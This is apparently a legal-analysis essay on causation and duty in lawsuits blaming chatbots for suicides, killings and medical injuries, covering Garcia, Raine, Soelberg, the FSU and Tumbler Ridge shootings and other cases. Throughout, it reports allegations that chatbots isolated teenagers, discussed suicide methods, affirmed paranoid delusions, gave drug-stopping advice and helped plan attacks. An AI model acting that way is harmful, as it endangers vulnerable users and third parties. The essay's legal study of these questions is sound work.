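Megan Garcia's complaint alleges that her son Sewell Setzer III started using Character.AI in April 2023, at 14, and became addicted within a couple of months. He withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. A therapist, who did not know about the app, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and thought social media was to blame. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later, exchanged messages with a chatbot character he had fallen in love with, and took his own life moments afterwards. Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, describes his death as the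 predictable result of months of manipulation by the characters. Her lawyers had to call the death predictable to answer the argument that his own act broke the chain of causation.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025), Judge Anne Conway assumed these allegations were true when deciding the motion to dismiss. Garcia conceded that the companies never had physical custody of Sewell but argued that their control over the app was enough. The judge noted that she cited no authority for this.

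The judge found a duty on another basis, *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), in which Florida's Supreme Court held that anyone whose activity creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" has a duty to reduce that risk or take precautions against it. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew of the dangers. The judge reasoned that by releasing the app, they had created a foreseeable risk that they could control.

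The defendants therefore lost on the point where Florida law seemed to favour them most. But the judge's short reasoning does not explain how the custody rule fits with the idea that creating a general risk is enough. If it is always enough, the custody rule will rarely protect anyone. One possible explanation is that the custody rule concerns people who merely failed to prevent a suicide, whereas Garcia accused the companies of helping to bring one about. The ruling does not bind other courts, and another court might not accept this distinction.

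The judge's ruling on causation was narrower than news coverage might suggest. She addressed proximate cause in the failure-to-warn claim. In Florida, such a claim fails if the plaintiff did not read the existing warning or already knew of the danger. The defendants argued that Garcia had not alleged that she made a practice of monitoring Sewell's technology or reading software warnings. The judge knew of no authority requiring Garcia to plead a history of heeding warnings, and held that it was enough to allege that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known. Garcia would have had to prove this at trial.

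In explaining why the app could count as a product, the judge also wrote that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. This resembles a finding of but-for causation, though it rests entirely on the complaint. Her rulings on duty and warnings do not address whether Sewell's act was a superseding cause.

The parties never returned to the question. They agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

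### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. Watwe (2025), in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, reported that the suit brings claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* pleads design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence.

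The parents argue on causation that ChatGPT made Adam's condition worse over time. According to the *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, the chatbot "actively worked to displace" his connections with his family, even when he said he felt close to them, and later discussed methods of suicide with him. The parents also allege that his decline followed a predictable pattern, which OpenAI's systems tracked but never stopped.

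If they can prove these allegations, the isolation supports factual cause, because it would have removed people who might have helped him, and the tracking supports foreseeability. Together, the isolation and tracking could also support an argument that suicide was the risk that made the design careless.

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said that a full reading of the chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said that Adam had told the chatbot he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that, according to the answer, Adam also told ChatGPT he had repeatedly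 reached out to people he trusted.

In its answer, OpenAI also claims that misuse caused or contributed to the harm "directly and proximately, in whole or in part", as quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. The company relies on its terms of use, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

These points belong to different parts of the law, and they would have different effects if a jury accepted them:

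| OpenAI's point | Legal category | Effect if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| He had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT | No factual cause | Complete defence, if he would have died anyway |
| ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times | No breach or defect; for the warning claims, no factual cause | Defeats the claims it answers |
| He reached out to other people | Fault of others, if they failed to act | Usually reduces OpenAI's share; rarely a superseding cause |
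| Misuse caused the death "in whole" | Superseding cause or the misuse defence | Complete defence |
| Misuse caused the death "in part" | Comparative fault | Reduces the award |
| He broke the terms of use | Evidence of misuse or comparative fault | None automatically |

The earlier suicidal thoughts are a serious factual-cause argument, but they don't settle the matter. They raise the risk he would have faced anyway, but his parents can still win if the wrong more than doubled it. Nobody can calculate either figure for one teenager, so the jury would have to rely on experts, the chat log and people who knew him. His earlier survival helps his parents a little, because he had lived with these thoughts for several years. (How existing illness affects the size of the damages is a separate matter.)

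The 100 directions to seek help could both help and hurt OpenAI. They suggest that the system did not ignore the danger and that another warning would have made no difference, which would rebut any heeding presumption. But each direction is also evidence that the system had detected a risk of suicide, and a jury might reasonably wonder why the conversations continued after dozens of them. To show factual cause, the parents would do better to compare what happened with what would have happened if the system had stopped discussing suicide methods, rather than if it had given another warning.

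Misuse is a complete defence only if it was unforeseeable. OpenAI will find that difficult to argue because its own terms prohibit this use, which suggests that the company anticipated it. The terms are also a contract, and Californians under 18 can generally disaffirm their contracts. Even if the contract stands, breaking a term does not by itself decide a tort claim, though jurors could treat the breach as evidence that he used the product improperly.

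On comparative fault, *Tate* favours the parents if the jury finds that Adam acted on an uncontrollable impulse. Duniway thought it would be anomalous to blame someone for an involuntary act that the defendant's own wrong had caused, so the jury should not then assign Adam a share of fault for the suicide itself. If the jury finds that the act was voluntary, OpenAI will argue superseding cause first and comparative fault as a fallback.

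### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate *Raine* and other suits from several California counties under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). According to the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the order covered 12 cases. OpenAI supported coordination, and Adam's father was one of two plaintiffs who opposed it. The judge paused all the cases, including OpenAI's challenges to the complaints, until a coordination trial judge took over.

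Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 suits before him by December 1, 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Searches up to early December found no ruling on causation in the coordinated cases. A related federal suit over a murder-suicide has produced only a procedural ruling. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused to stay or dismiss the suit in favour of a similar state case, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

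One of the newer suits shows how the rules on factual cause and superseding cause can work against each other. It concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. Tech Justice Law, which represents his family, says that he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT, unprompted, drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

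If these facts are true, Mathias's family has a stronger case on factual cause than Adam's parents, because there is no earlier illness to blame. But the family may have a weaker answer to superseding cause. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026), his father said the conversations made Mathias believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. Under *Tate*, a boy persuaded by a chatbot might have made a voluntary choice. His family would then have to show that the conversations caused a mental illness, or persuade the court to answer the question that Duniway left open and hold OpenAI liable for a foreseeable suicide.

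The second approach seems better suited to these cases. The uncontrollable-impulse test was designed for injuries that damage a person's mind, such as a train crash followed by insanity. It fits poorly where the alleged wrong is that a machine encouraged a decision. A rule that depends on voluntary choice also assumes more maturity than many 15-year-olds have. But California's trial courts must follow the state's appeal courts, so a plaintiff would need to show that *Tate* does not rule out the second approach.

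### Users who follow bad medical advice

A person who follows medical advice usually wants to get better, so the special rule about suicide does not apply. Bad advice ordinarily does harm because people act on it. Under section 311 of the older Restatement (Second), a person who carelessly gives false information is liable for physical harm that results when someone reasonably relies on it. It would make little sense to recognise such a claim and then treat the reliance as a superseding cause.

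People injured after relying on published information have not always been able to hold the publisher liable. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate wild mushrooms after consulting a mushroom encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher because it had no duty to check the book's accuracy and because the ideas in a book are not a product. The court did not base its decision on the readers' choice to eat the mushrooms. A chatbot company could make the same argument about duty, but a chatbot, unlike an encyclopedia, can prompt a user for symptoms and adapt its answer to them.

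How foreseeable reliance is depends on the conversation and on how the company presents the service. Reliance is easiest to foresee when a clinic offers the chatbot to its own patients, as in Ana's case. It is also easier to foresee when the answer is specific, uses the person's own details and tells them what to do next. An instruction to rest tonight is therefore stronger evidence that reliance was foreseeable than a general remark that headaches often pass. The danger of the action also matters, since a user might follow a suggestion to drink more water without hesitating but would normally hesitate before stopping a prescribed drug.

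The two medical suits against OpenAI illustrate the difference. According to Law360, the pastor alleges that ChatGPT often couched its medical advice in spiritual guidance. If he can prove this, it supports reliance, because the chatbot had adapted its answers to what he was likely to trust. The advice also led him to do nothing, and doing nothing is easy. His main difficulty will be factual cause. He must show that he would otherwise have seen a doctor sooner, which he can testify to himself, and that the doctor would probably have found and treated the problem before the massive embolism.

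In the epilepsy case, the parents allege that ChatGPT's tapering schedule for their daughter amounted to practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360. A schedule is meant to be followed, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that her following it was unforeseeable. But a user who stops taking a prescribed medicine is departing from a doctor's instructions, and OpenAI could raise that as comparative fault.

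The case may depend on who first suggested stopping. Laguerre (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Medical Advice Death* that the suit alleges ChatGPT advised her to stop taking the medicine. If it did, her parents can compare what happened with what would have happened had she kept taking it. But if she had already decided to stop and asked only how to do so, OpenAI could argue that she would have stopped anyway, perhaps more abruptly. Her parents would then have to show that a careful answer, such as a refusal and an urgent instruction to call her doctor, would probably have changed her mind. The two cases would be hard to tell apart without a chat log.

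### What a disclaimer changes

OpenAI tells users in its terms not to treat ChatGPT's answers as a substitute for professional advice, and many health chatbots display a similar notice. Such a notice can have several effects, and companies sometimes treat it as if it had all of them.

As a warning, a notice can help show that the company took reasonable care, or that a user's reliance was unreasonable. Its strength depends on what the user saw. A sentence in terms of use that few people open is weak. A message above the answer saying that a head injury in someone on blood thinners needs hospital care is much stronger, and might by itself have led Ana to go to hospital. A notice is also weaker if the chatbot contradicts it. A user who reads that the system cannot give medical advice and then receives a personal dosing schedule has some reason to believe the schedule.

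A disclaimer can also affect factual cause. If the complaint is that the company failed to warn, a user who ignored one clear warning will find it harder to prove that she would have followed another. This does not help the company much when the complaint is about something else. Ana's claim is about the alert step, and ignoring a line of small print doesn't mean she would have ignored a call from the clinic.

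Companies may also try to use the terms as a waiver of liability. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the Supreme Court of California refused to enforce a release that a hospital had required a patient to sign on admission. It reasoned that the hospital provided an essential public service and that patients were in no position to bargain. The clinic chain would face the same objection if it made patients give up negligence claims before using its chatbot. A general-purpose chatbot is less like a hospital, so its owner has a stronger argument for enforcing a waiver. However, California courts generally do not let sellers disclaim strict liability for injuries from defective products.

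A disclaimer does not normally make the user's reliance a superseding cause. A company that warns people not to follow medical answers has foreseen that some people will follow them. The notice is more useful for comparative fault, because a jury could decide that a user who read and understood it should bear part of the loss. Ana was asking her own clinic for advice, so her share would probably be small.

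## When a third person commits the crime

Suppose a burglar breaks in and attacks Ana while she is resting at home. As with the collapsed ceiling, the clinic chain would not have to pay for her injuries, because the alert had nothing to do with burglars.

Older courts treated nearly every deliberate crime as a superseding cause. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (Kentucky, 1910), gasoline leaked from a derailed tank car and exploded when a man named Duerr struck a match. Duerr said he had been lighting a cigar, but other evidence suggested that he had meant to start a fire. The court held that the railway could be liable if he had been careless but not if he had acted maliciously. The usual justification is that someone who freely chooses to do harm is responsible for it in a way that nobody earlier in the chain of causes is. Hart and Honoré defended a version of this view.

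### When the risk of crime made the conduct careless

The main exception is for conduct that is careless because someone may take advantage of it to commit a crime. Under section 449 of the Restatement (Second), a third person's act does not relieve the defendant of liability if the likelihood of that act is one of the hazards that made the defendant negligent. For example, if a hotel leaves its master keys on the front desk and a thief takes one, the theft does not relieve the hotel of liability. Section 19 of the Restatement (Third) applies the same idea to breach, so conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with, or permits, someone else's wrongdoing. If a jury finds a defendant careless for that reason, the crime will nearly always fall within the scope of liability too.

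So if the chatbot had carelessly told a violent former husband where Ana was living, the chain could not call his attack a superseding cause. *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003) is a similar case. An internet information broker sold a young woman's workplace address to a man who was obsessed with her, and he shot her as she left work. The New Hampshire Supreme Court held that a broker owes a duty of care to the person whose details it sells, because stalking is a foreseeable result.

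California's courts can be strict about how foreseeable the crime must be. In *Wiener v. Southcoast Childcare Centers* (2004), a man deliberately drove his car through a nursery's chain-link fence and killed two children. A mail truck had once gone through the fence by accident, but nobody had committed a similar crime there. The Supreme Court of California ruled for the nursery because the attack was not foreseeable enough. On this reasoning, a chatbot's history of giving bad medical advice would be weak evidence that its developer should have expected a murder, while earlier attacks by its users would be much better evidence.

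### Two accusations against an AI company

Plaintiffs suing over attacks by chatbot users claim that the chatbot's output encouraged or equipped the attacker, or that the company saw warning signs and did nothing. They often make both claims in the same complaint.

| | Output encouraged or equipped the attacker | Company ignored warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected version of events | The same user gets safe answers | The company reports the user or keeps him off the service |
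| What the plaintiff must prove | With safe answers, he would not have hurt this victim | Police or others would have acted, and that would have prevented the injury |
| Likely reply on causation | He had already decided, or could have found the information elsewhere | A report would have changed nothing |
| Likely reply on duty | The company was only supplying information | The company had no duty to control or report him |

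A company ordinarily owes reasonable care when it increases the danger of an attack, but usually owes no duty when it merely fails to prevent one, unless there is a special relationship. Plaintiffs who argue that a company should have acted on warning signs therefore have more trouble establishing a duty, and a judge can dismiss the claim before anyone has investigated causation.

Encouraging a crime and equipping someone to commit it also need separate proof of causation. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" for murdering him. If the delusions gave her the motive, the chatbot may be a but-for cause even if the plan was useless. If she already wanted to kill him, the chatbot is a but-for cause only if the plan made a difference.

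### What the closest precedents would mean for a chatbot

*Weirum v. RKO General* (Supreme Court of California, 1975) is the best precedent for a plaintiff who claims that words led to an injury. A Los Angeles radio station with a large teenage audience announced where one of its disc jockeys was driving and offered cash to the first listener to reach him. Two teenagers chasing the disc jockey forced Ronald Weirum's car off the road, killing Weirum. The court upheld a verdict against the station. The station was liable even though other people's bad driving had inflicted the harm, because the contest encouraged such driving. Liability did not require a special relationship between the station and Weirum, because the station itself had created the risk.

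A chatbot that urges on a would-be attacker resembles the station, and its messages fit one person's circumstances more closely than any broadcast could. But the teenagers in *Weirum* caused the death by driving recklessly, so the court did not have to decide whether a deliberate killing would have broken the chain of causation. Later courts have also read *Weirum* narrowly. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), where parents blamed Ozzy Osbourne's songs for their son's suicide, a California appeal court distinguished recorded music from a live broadcast that urged listeners to act at once. A chatbot also responds live, but many of its replies only answer a question rather than urge action.

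*United States v. Stevens* (Florida, 2008) arose from the murder of Robert Stevens, who died in 2001 after somebody mailed anthrax to his workplace. His widow alleged that the anthrax came from a government laboratory with careless security. Florida's Supreme Court held that a laboratory handling such materials owes the public a duty of reasonable care to keep them from being stolen and spread. The court relied on *McCain*, the Florida case about creating foreseeable risks, which later supported Megan Garcia's claim.

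*Stevens* would help a plaintiff most if someone stole a dangerous model, or used one to make a weapon that few people could otherwise make. It would help less if the model gave an attacker ordinary facts about guns or crowded places, which are available without the company's help. The ruling was also about duty, so the widow still had to prove that the anthrax had come from the laboratory.

Negligent entrustment is liability for handing a dangerous thing to someone the defendant knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (Florida, 1997), a store sold a rifle to a drunk man, who shot and paralysed his former girlfriend. Florida's Supreme Court held that the store could be liable. A plaintiff suing an AI company would first have to persuade the court that access to a chatbot counts as handing over a thing. The claim also depends on what the company knew about the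 user, so it suits a case in which the company's own systems had flagged him. Causation was easy to prove in *Kitchen* because the store sold the rifle used in the shooting, but an attacker who uses a chatbot has to get a weapon somewhere else.

The leading case on warning signs is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (Supreme Court of California, 1976). Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at a university clinic in Berkeley that he intended to kill a woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. The court held that therapists who know, or by professional standards should know, that a patient is seriously dangerous to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

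A California statute now limits this liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill some unnamed child in the neighbourhood, and he killed a five-year-old. The Supreme Court of California found no duty to warn, because the offender had not identified a particular child. A user who talks to a chatbot about a mass shooting may not have identified a particular victim either. A Florida appeal court declined to follow *Tarasoff* at all in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991).

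### Why aiding and abetting is a separate question

Defendants can point to two unanimous US Supreme Court rulings in favour of companies whose products criminals used, but both concerned aiding and abetting. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued social media companies under an anti-terrorism statute, because the group had used their platforms. The Court held that the companies had not consciously and culpably taken part in the attack. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico alleged that American gunmakers had helped dealers supply its drug cartels. Mexico had to plausibly allege aiding and abetting to get around a federal statute that protects gunmakers, and the Court held that it had not. The Court had also agreed to consider proximate cause but did not decide that question.

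A defendant who aids and abets is liable for someone else's wrong, so the claim generally requires that the defendant knew of the wrong and intended to help. Negligence concerns the defendant's own carelessness, so a company that knew nothing of a user's plan could defeat an aiding-and-abetting claim and still be liable for carelessly ignoring the risk of such plans.

Florida has made the harder accusation. NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* reported that in June 2026 the state accused the company of aiding and abetting mass shooters. A federal judge has since returned the suit to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida prosecutors are also considering criminal responsibility, and have reviewed the Florida State University gunman's chat logs to see whether ChatGPT aided or abetted the crime (Fortune,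 2026).

### The Soelberg killings

On August 5, 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Her executor, First County Bank, is suing OpenAI in state court in San Francisco over her death. The administrator of his estate, Emily Lyons, is suing OpenAI in federal court over his death. Both estates allege that ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions over hundreds of hours of conversation. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs blame the chatbot's tendency to agree with users, and memory features that built on earlier conversations.

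If the allegations are true, Adams's estate has a good answer to the superseding-cause argument. The traditional rule depends on the criminal's free choice, and a man who kills his mother because of a delusion that she is trying to kill him has not chosen freely in the ordinary sense. Factual cause may be harder to prove. Lyons's complaint, which Courthouse News quotes, alleges that the deaths "would not have occurred but for" Soelberg's relationship with ChatGPT. But it also describes a delusional world that he "was more than ready to believe", and OpenAI can use that phrase to argue that he was already ill and would have become violent anyway. The plaintiffs' best evidence would be an exchange in the logs where he doubted a delusion and the chatbot confirmed it.

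On April 13, 2026, Chief Judge Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal suit under the *Colorado River* doctrine, which lets a federal court give way to a parallel state case in exceptional circumstances. He wrote that whether ChatGPT encouraged violence against others in a way that caused Adams's death was "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it encouraged self-harm in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide. He added that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risk the company knew about, and that the two risks may differ.

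The judge treated causation as a separate question for each death, even though the same conversations preceded both, so one estate could win and the other lose. He did not decide whether OpenAI owed either estate a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective, or whether it caused either death. No court had reported a decision on causation in either suit by early December 2026.

Soelberg's estate might face a further obstacle in England. In *Henderson v Dorset Healthcare* (2020), a woman killed her mother during a psychotic episode after a hospital trust negligently failed to return her to hospital. The UK Supreme Court barred her claim against the trust because it arose from her own crime. A claim over Soelberg's suicide alone might be easier to separate from the killing.

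### The Florida State University shooting

Phoenix Ikner is accused of killing two people at Florida State University on April 17, 2025. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the attack, sued in May 2026, and her *Complaint* (2026) names Ikner as a defendant along with the OpenAI companies. Elizabeth Mall sued in July and Reese Gourley, a survivor, sued in August, according to *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026). Unlike Soelberg and the Tumbler Ridge gunwoman, Ikner is alive and could in principle testify about how much ChatGPT influenced him. But he can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate him, and he has an obvious reason to blame the chatbot.

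PBS reported that state authorities say ChatGPT gave him information about weapons and about the timing and location of an attack. OpenAI answers that the information was widely available from public sources, which is a but-for argument. Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) instead alleges that the attack would have been impossible without ChatGPT.

That is more than a plaintiff needs to prove. The injury in Joshi's case is her husband's death, not the attack itself. If Ikner chose the time and place because of an answer from ChatGPT, a refusal might have led him to go there at another hour, when Chabba was somewhere else. OpenAI could reply that the timing was only a coincidence, as when a speeding driver reaches a spot just as a tree falls on it. That reply is weaker if the advice was about how to hurt more people, because additional victims are the risk that made the advice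 dangerous.

Joshi also relies on warning signs. According to CyberScoop, her complaint alleges that ChatGPT could recall Ikner's earlier conversations and that hundreds of chats together should have revealed a threat, possibly one specific to his university. This avoids the objection that each question looked harmless by itself, but the threat may seem clear only in hindsight. Suppose a system flags 100,000 users a year and ten of them go on to attack someone. Reporting every flagged user would mean 99,990 reports about people who would not attack anyone. Joshi would have to show that Ikner's chats stood out from those of other flagged users and that a report would have saved her husband.

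In September 2026, OpenAI moved to dismiss one of these suits, arguing in part that it had no duty to warn, Law360 reported. In October, Joshi told the court that the company could not use the First Amendment as a defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The duty-to-warn argument applies to the claim about warning signs, while the free-speech defence applies to what ChatGPT wrote.

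Florida law may divide the claims in the same way. *McCain* and *Stevens* favour Joshi if she can show that OpenAI created the risk, but *Boynton* favours OpenAI if she argues only that it should have reported Ikner. *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT* (Agraz, 2026) reports that her suit also pleads negligent entrustment. That claim would again depend on what OpenAI knew about Ikner. No ruling on the motion had been reported by early December.

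### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then six people at a secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI faces 41 suits in federal court in California. Thirty of them, filed in September, allege that ChatGPT induced the attack, according to a Guardian report quoted by Edelson (2026), the plaintiffs' law firm.

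The warning signs are better documented here than in Florida. OpenAI's safety system flagged Van Rootselaar's account for conversations involving gun violence, and the company closed it in June 2025 without telling the police. She then opened another account. According to McIntyre (2026), *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, the plaintiffs allege that two employees who reviewed the account thought she posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reported that the province, also a plaintiff, alleges that the company's leadership rejected the recommendation. OpenAI says the threat did not meet its threshold for notifying police.

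Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that a duty like the one in *Tarasoff* should apply because ChatGPT acted somewhat like a therapist for Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replied in November that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That is a good answer to any claim under the statute, but it does not fully answer an argument based on *Tarasoff*, which applied the wider rule about special relationships. *Thompson* may be a bigger problem for Stacey, unless the logs contain threats by Van Rootselaar against particular people or this school.

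If the court finds a duty, the families still have to prove what a report would have achieved. Canadian police can get a warrant to seize guns from a dangerous person. Suppose, using invented figures, that there was a 90% chance that a report in June 2025 would have led the police to visit, a 70% chance that they would then have removed every gun within her reach, and a 70% chance that she would not have found another in the next eight months. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance of all three is only about 44%. *Tarasoff* illustrates the problem, because the campus police knew about Poddar and released him.

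The plaintiffs could ask for the leniency the court showed in *Zuchowicz*, because a report is meant to let the police step in. They could also argue that OpenAI should have kept her off the service after the ban. She would then not have received ChatGPT's later replies, but she would still have had her plans and access to guns, so this claim depends on proof that the later conversations encouraged or equipped her.

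Much of the evidence about the police, mental-health providers and school is in British Columbia. OpenAI relied on this when it asked for the cases to go to Canadian courts, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). McIntyre reported that the families reply that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that British Columbia's wrongful death rules could leave some families with very little. Canadian law on duty of care may also be less favourable to them. In *Rankin's Garage v. J.J.* (2018), two teenagers stole an unlocked car from a garage, and one suffered a serious brain injury when it crashed. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the garage owed the injured teenager no duty because, although theft was foreseeable, there was not enough evidence that injury from unsafe driving was foreseeable. OpenAI's internal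 reviews would give the Tumbler Ridge families much stronger evidence of foreseeable physical harm than the plaintiff had in *Rankin's*.

CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the chat logs on December 3, with narrow redactions. She described ChatGPT's responses to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems as "a central issue in these cases". Her order decided only whether the logs should stay secret, and she had not ruled on OpenAI's motion to dismiss by December 5. The logs may help show what encouraged Van Rootselaar, but they cannot show what the police would have done with a report.

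Ramakrishnan expects tort liability to give companies an incentive to look less hard for problems. A ruling for the families could also strengthen that incentive, because a company that reviewed no flagged conversations would have no rejected recommendation to explain. Courts could reduce the incentive by treating a failure to monitor as careless too, but they would then have to recognise a much broader duty than the one in *Tarasoff*.

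## When a doctor, driver or other operator stands between the AI and the injury

The telephone nurse who spoke to Ana was careless but meant no harm, and courts rarely treat ordinary carelessness as a superseding cause. People often make mistakes, so a company that creates a danger has to expect that someone will later fail to deal with it.

In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (New York, 1980), a contractor working on a gas main under a street had put up only a flimsy barrier against traffic. A driver with epilepsy, who had neglected to take his medicine, had a seizure and drove through it. The car hit a worker and splashed him with boiling enamel. The contractor argued that the driver's negligence broke the chain of causation. New York's highest court disagreed, because the risk of a car coming through was what made the flimsy barrier careless.

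### The rule on medical mistakes

Under Section 35 of the Restatement (Third), someone who wrongfully injures another person is also liable for any extra harm from the treatment the injury requires, as long as that harm comes from a risk inherent in giving aid. If a careless driver breaks a pedestrian's leg and a surgeon sets it badly, the driver is liable for the resulting limp as well as the break. The driver would not be liable if the surgeon stole the patient's watch, because theft is not a risk inherent in giving aid.

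English courts reach similar results. In *Webb v Barclays Bank* (Court of Appeal, 2001), an employee tripped on the bank's premises and injured her knee, and a surgeon then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The bank remained partly liable for the amputation. The court thought that only grossly negligent treatment should break the chain of causation.

Section 35 doesn't quite fit Ana's case, because the clinic chain did not cause the bleed that the nurse should have recognised. It would fit if a chatbot told a healthy man to take a dangerous dose of a drug and a hospital then mishandled the overdose. For Ana, a court would apply the general test in section 34 and decide whether the nurse's mistake was among the risks that made the chain careless.

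### The learned-intermediary doctrine

Under the learned-intermediary doctrine, a company that makes a prescription drug usually meets its duty to warn by giving adequate information to the prescribing doctor, who knows the patient and can weigh the risks, rather than warning the patient directly. Courts apply the same rule to many medical devices, and a developer that sells diagnostic AI to hospitals would like them to extend it to diagnostic AI.

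The learned intermediary doctrine determines who must receive the warning. It does not make a doctor's mistake a superseding cause, and it does not protect a company whose warning to the doctor was inadequate. It also is not normally a defence to a claim that the design itself was defective.

Even when a warning was inadequate, the patient has to prove that a better one would have made a difference. In *Himes v. Somatics* (Supreme Court of California, 2024), a patient blamed an electroconvulsive therapy device for brain damage and memory loss. The manufacturer argued that she had to show that her doctor would not have prescribed the treatment if properly warned. The court held that she could instead show that the doctor would have passed the warning on and that a reasonable person in her position would then have refused the treatment. Canada's Supreme Court required less in *Hollis v. Dow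 Corning* (1995), a breast implant case, where the patient did not have to prove that her surgeon would have passed the warning on.

Under *Himes*, a patient injured after an AI system missed a tumour could win even if her doctor would have kept using the system. She could do so by showing that the doctor would have told her about the system's error rate, and that a reasonable patient would then have asked for a second opinion.

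There is a good case for extending the learned intermediary doctrine to diagnostic AI. The patient may never see the system, and its developer has no practical way to warn her. The doctor can examine her, order more tests and disregard the output. A warning about how often the software misses small tumours is more useful to a radiologist than to a patient.

The main argument against treating the doctor as a learned intermediary is that the doctor may not know enough to judge the AI's output. A drug label lists side effects that doctors can watch for, but a risk score of 12% may come with no reasons, and the model may have changed since the doctor last read the documentation. The hospital's managers may also have chosen the system and required staff to use it.

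I would extend the doctrine only to systems whose output the doctor can check. If software marks a spot on a scan, a radiologist can look at the spot, although checking the unmarked areas takes longer. The radiologist cannot check an unexplained score in the same way. Congress made a similar distinction in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which exempts some software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

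None of this would help the clinic chain much, because no professional reviewed its chatbot's advice before Ana read it.

### How well human reviewers catch wrong answers

Research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much, suggests that human reviewers often miss AI errors. A missed error may therefore not look extraordinary, even though companies often describe the reviewer, or "human in the loop", as the safeguard against such errors.

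In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues report a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of AI training. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. These averages include the three cases where both groups received sound advice, so the effect on the three flawed cases was probably about twice as large.

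Rosbach and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The experts abandoned initially correct assessments after wrong advice at a rate of 7%. They still did better overall with the AI than without it, so a hospital may have good reason to use such a system even though it sometimes misleads staff.

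Experience only partly protects operators from being misled by an AI's errors. In an experiment with 27 radiologists, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that very experienced readers rated about 82% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and about 45% when it was wrong.

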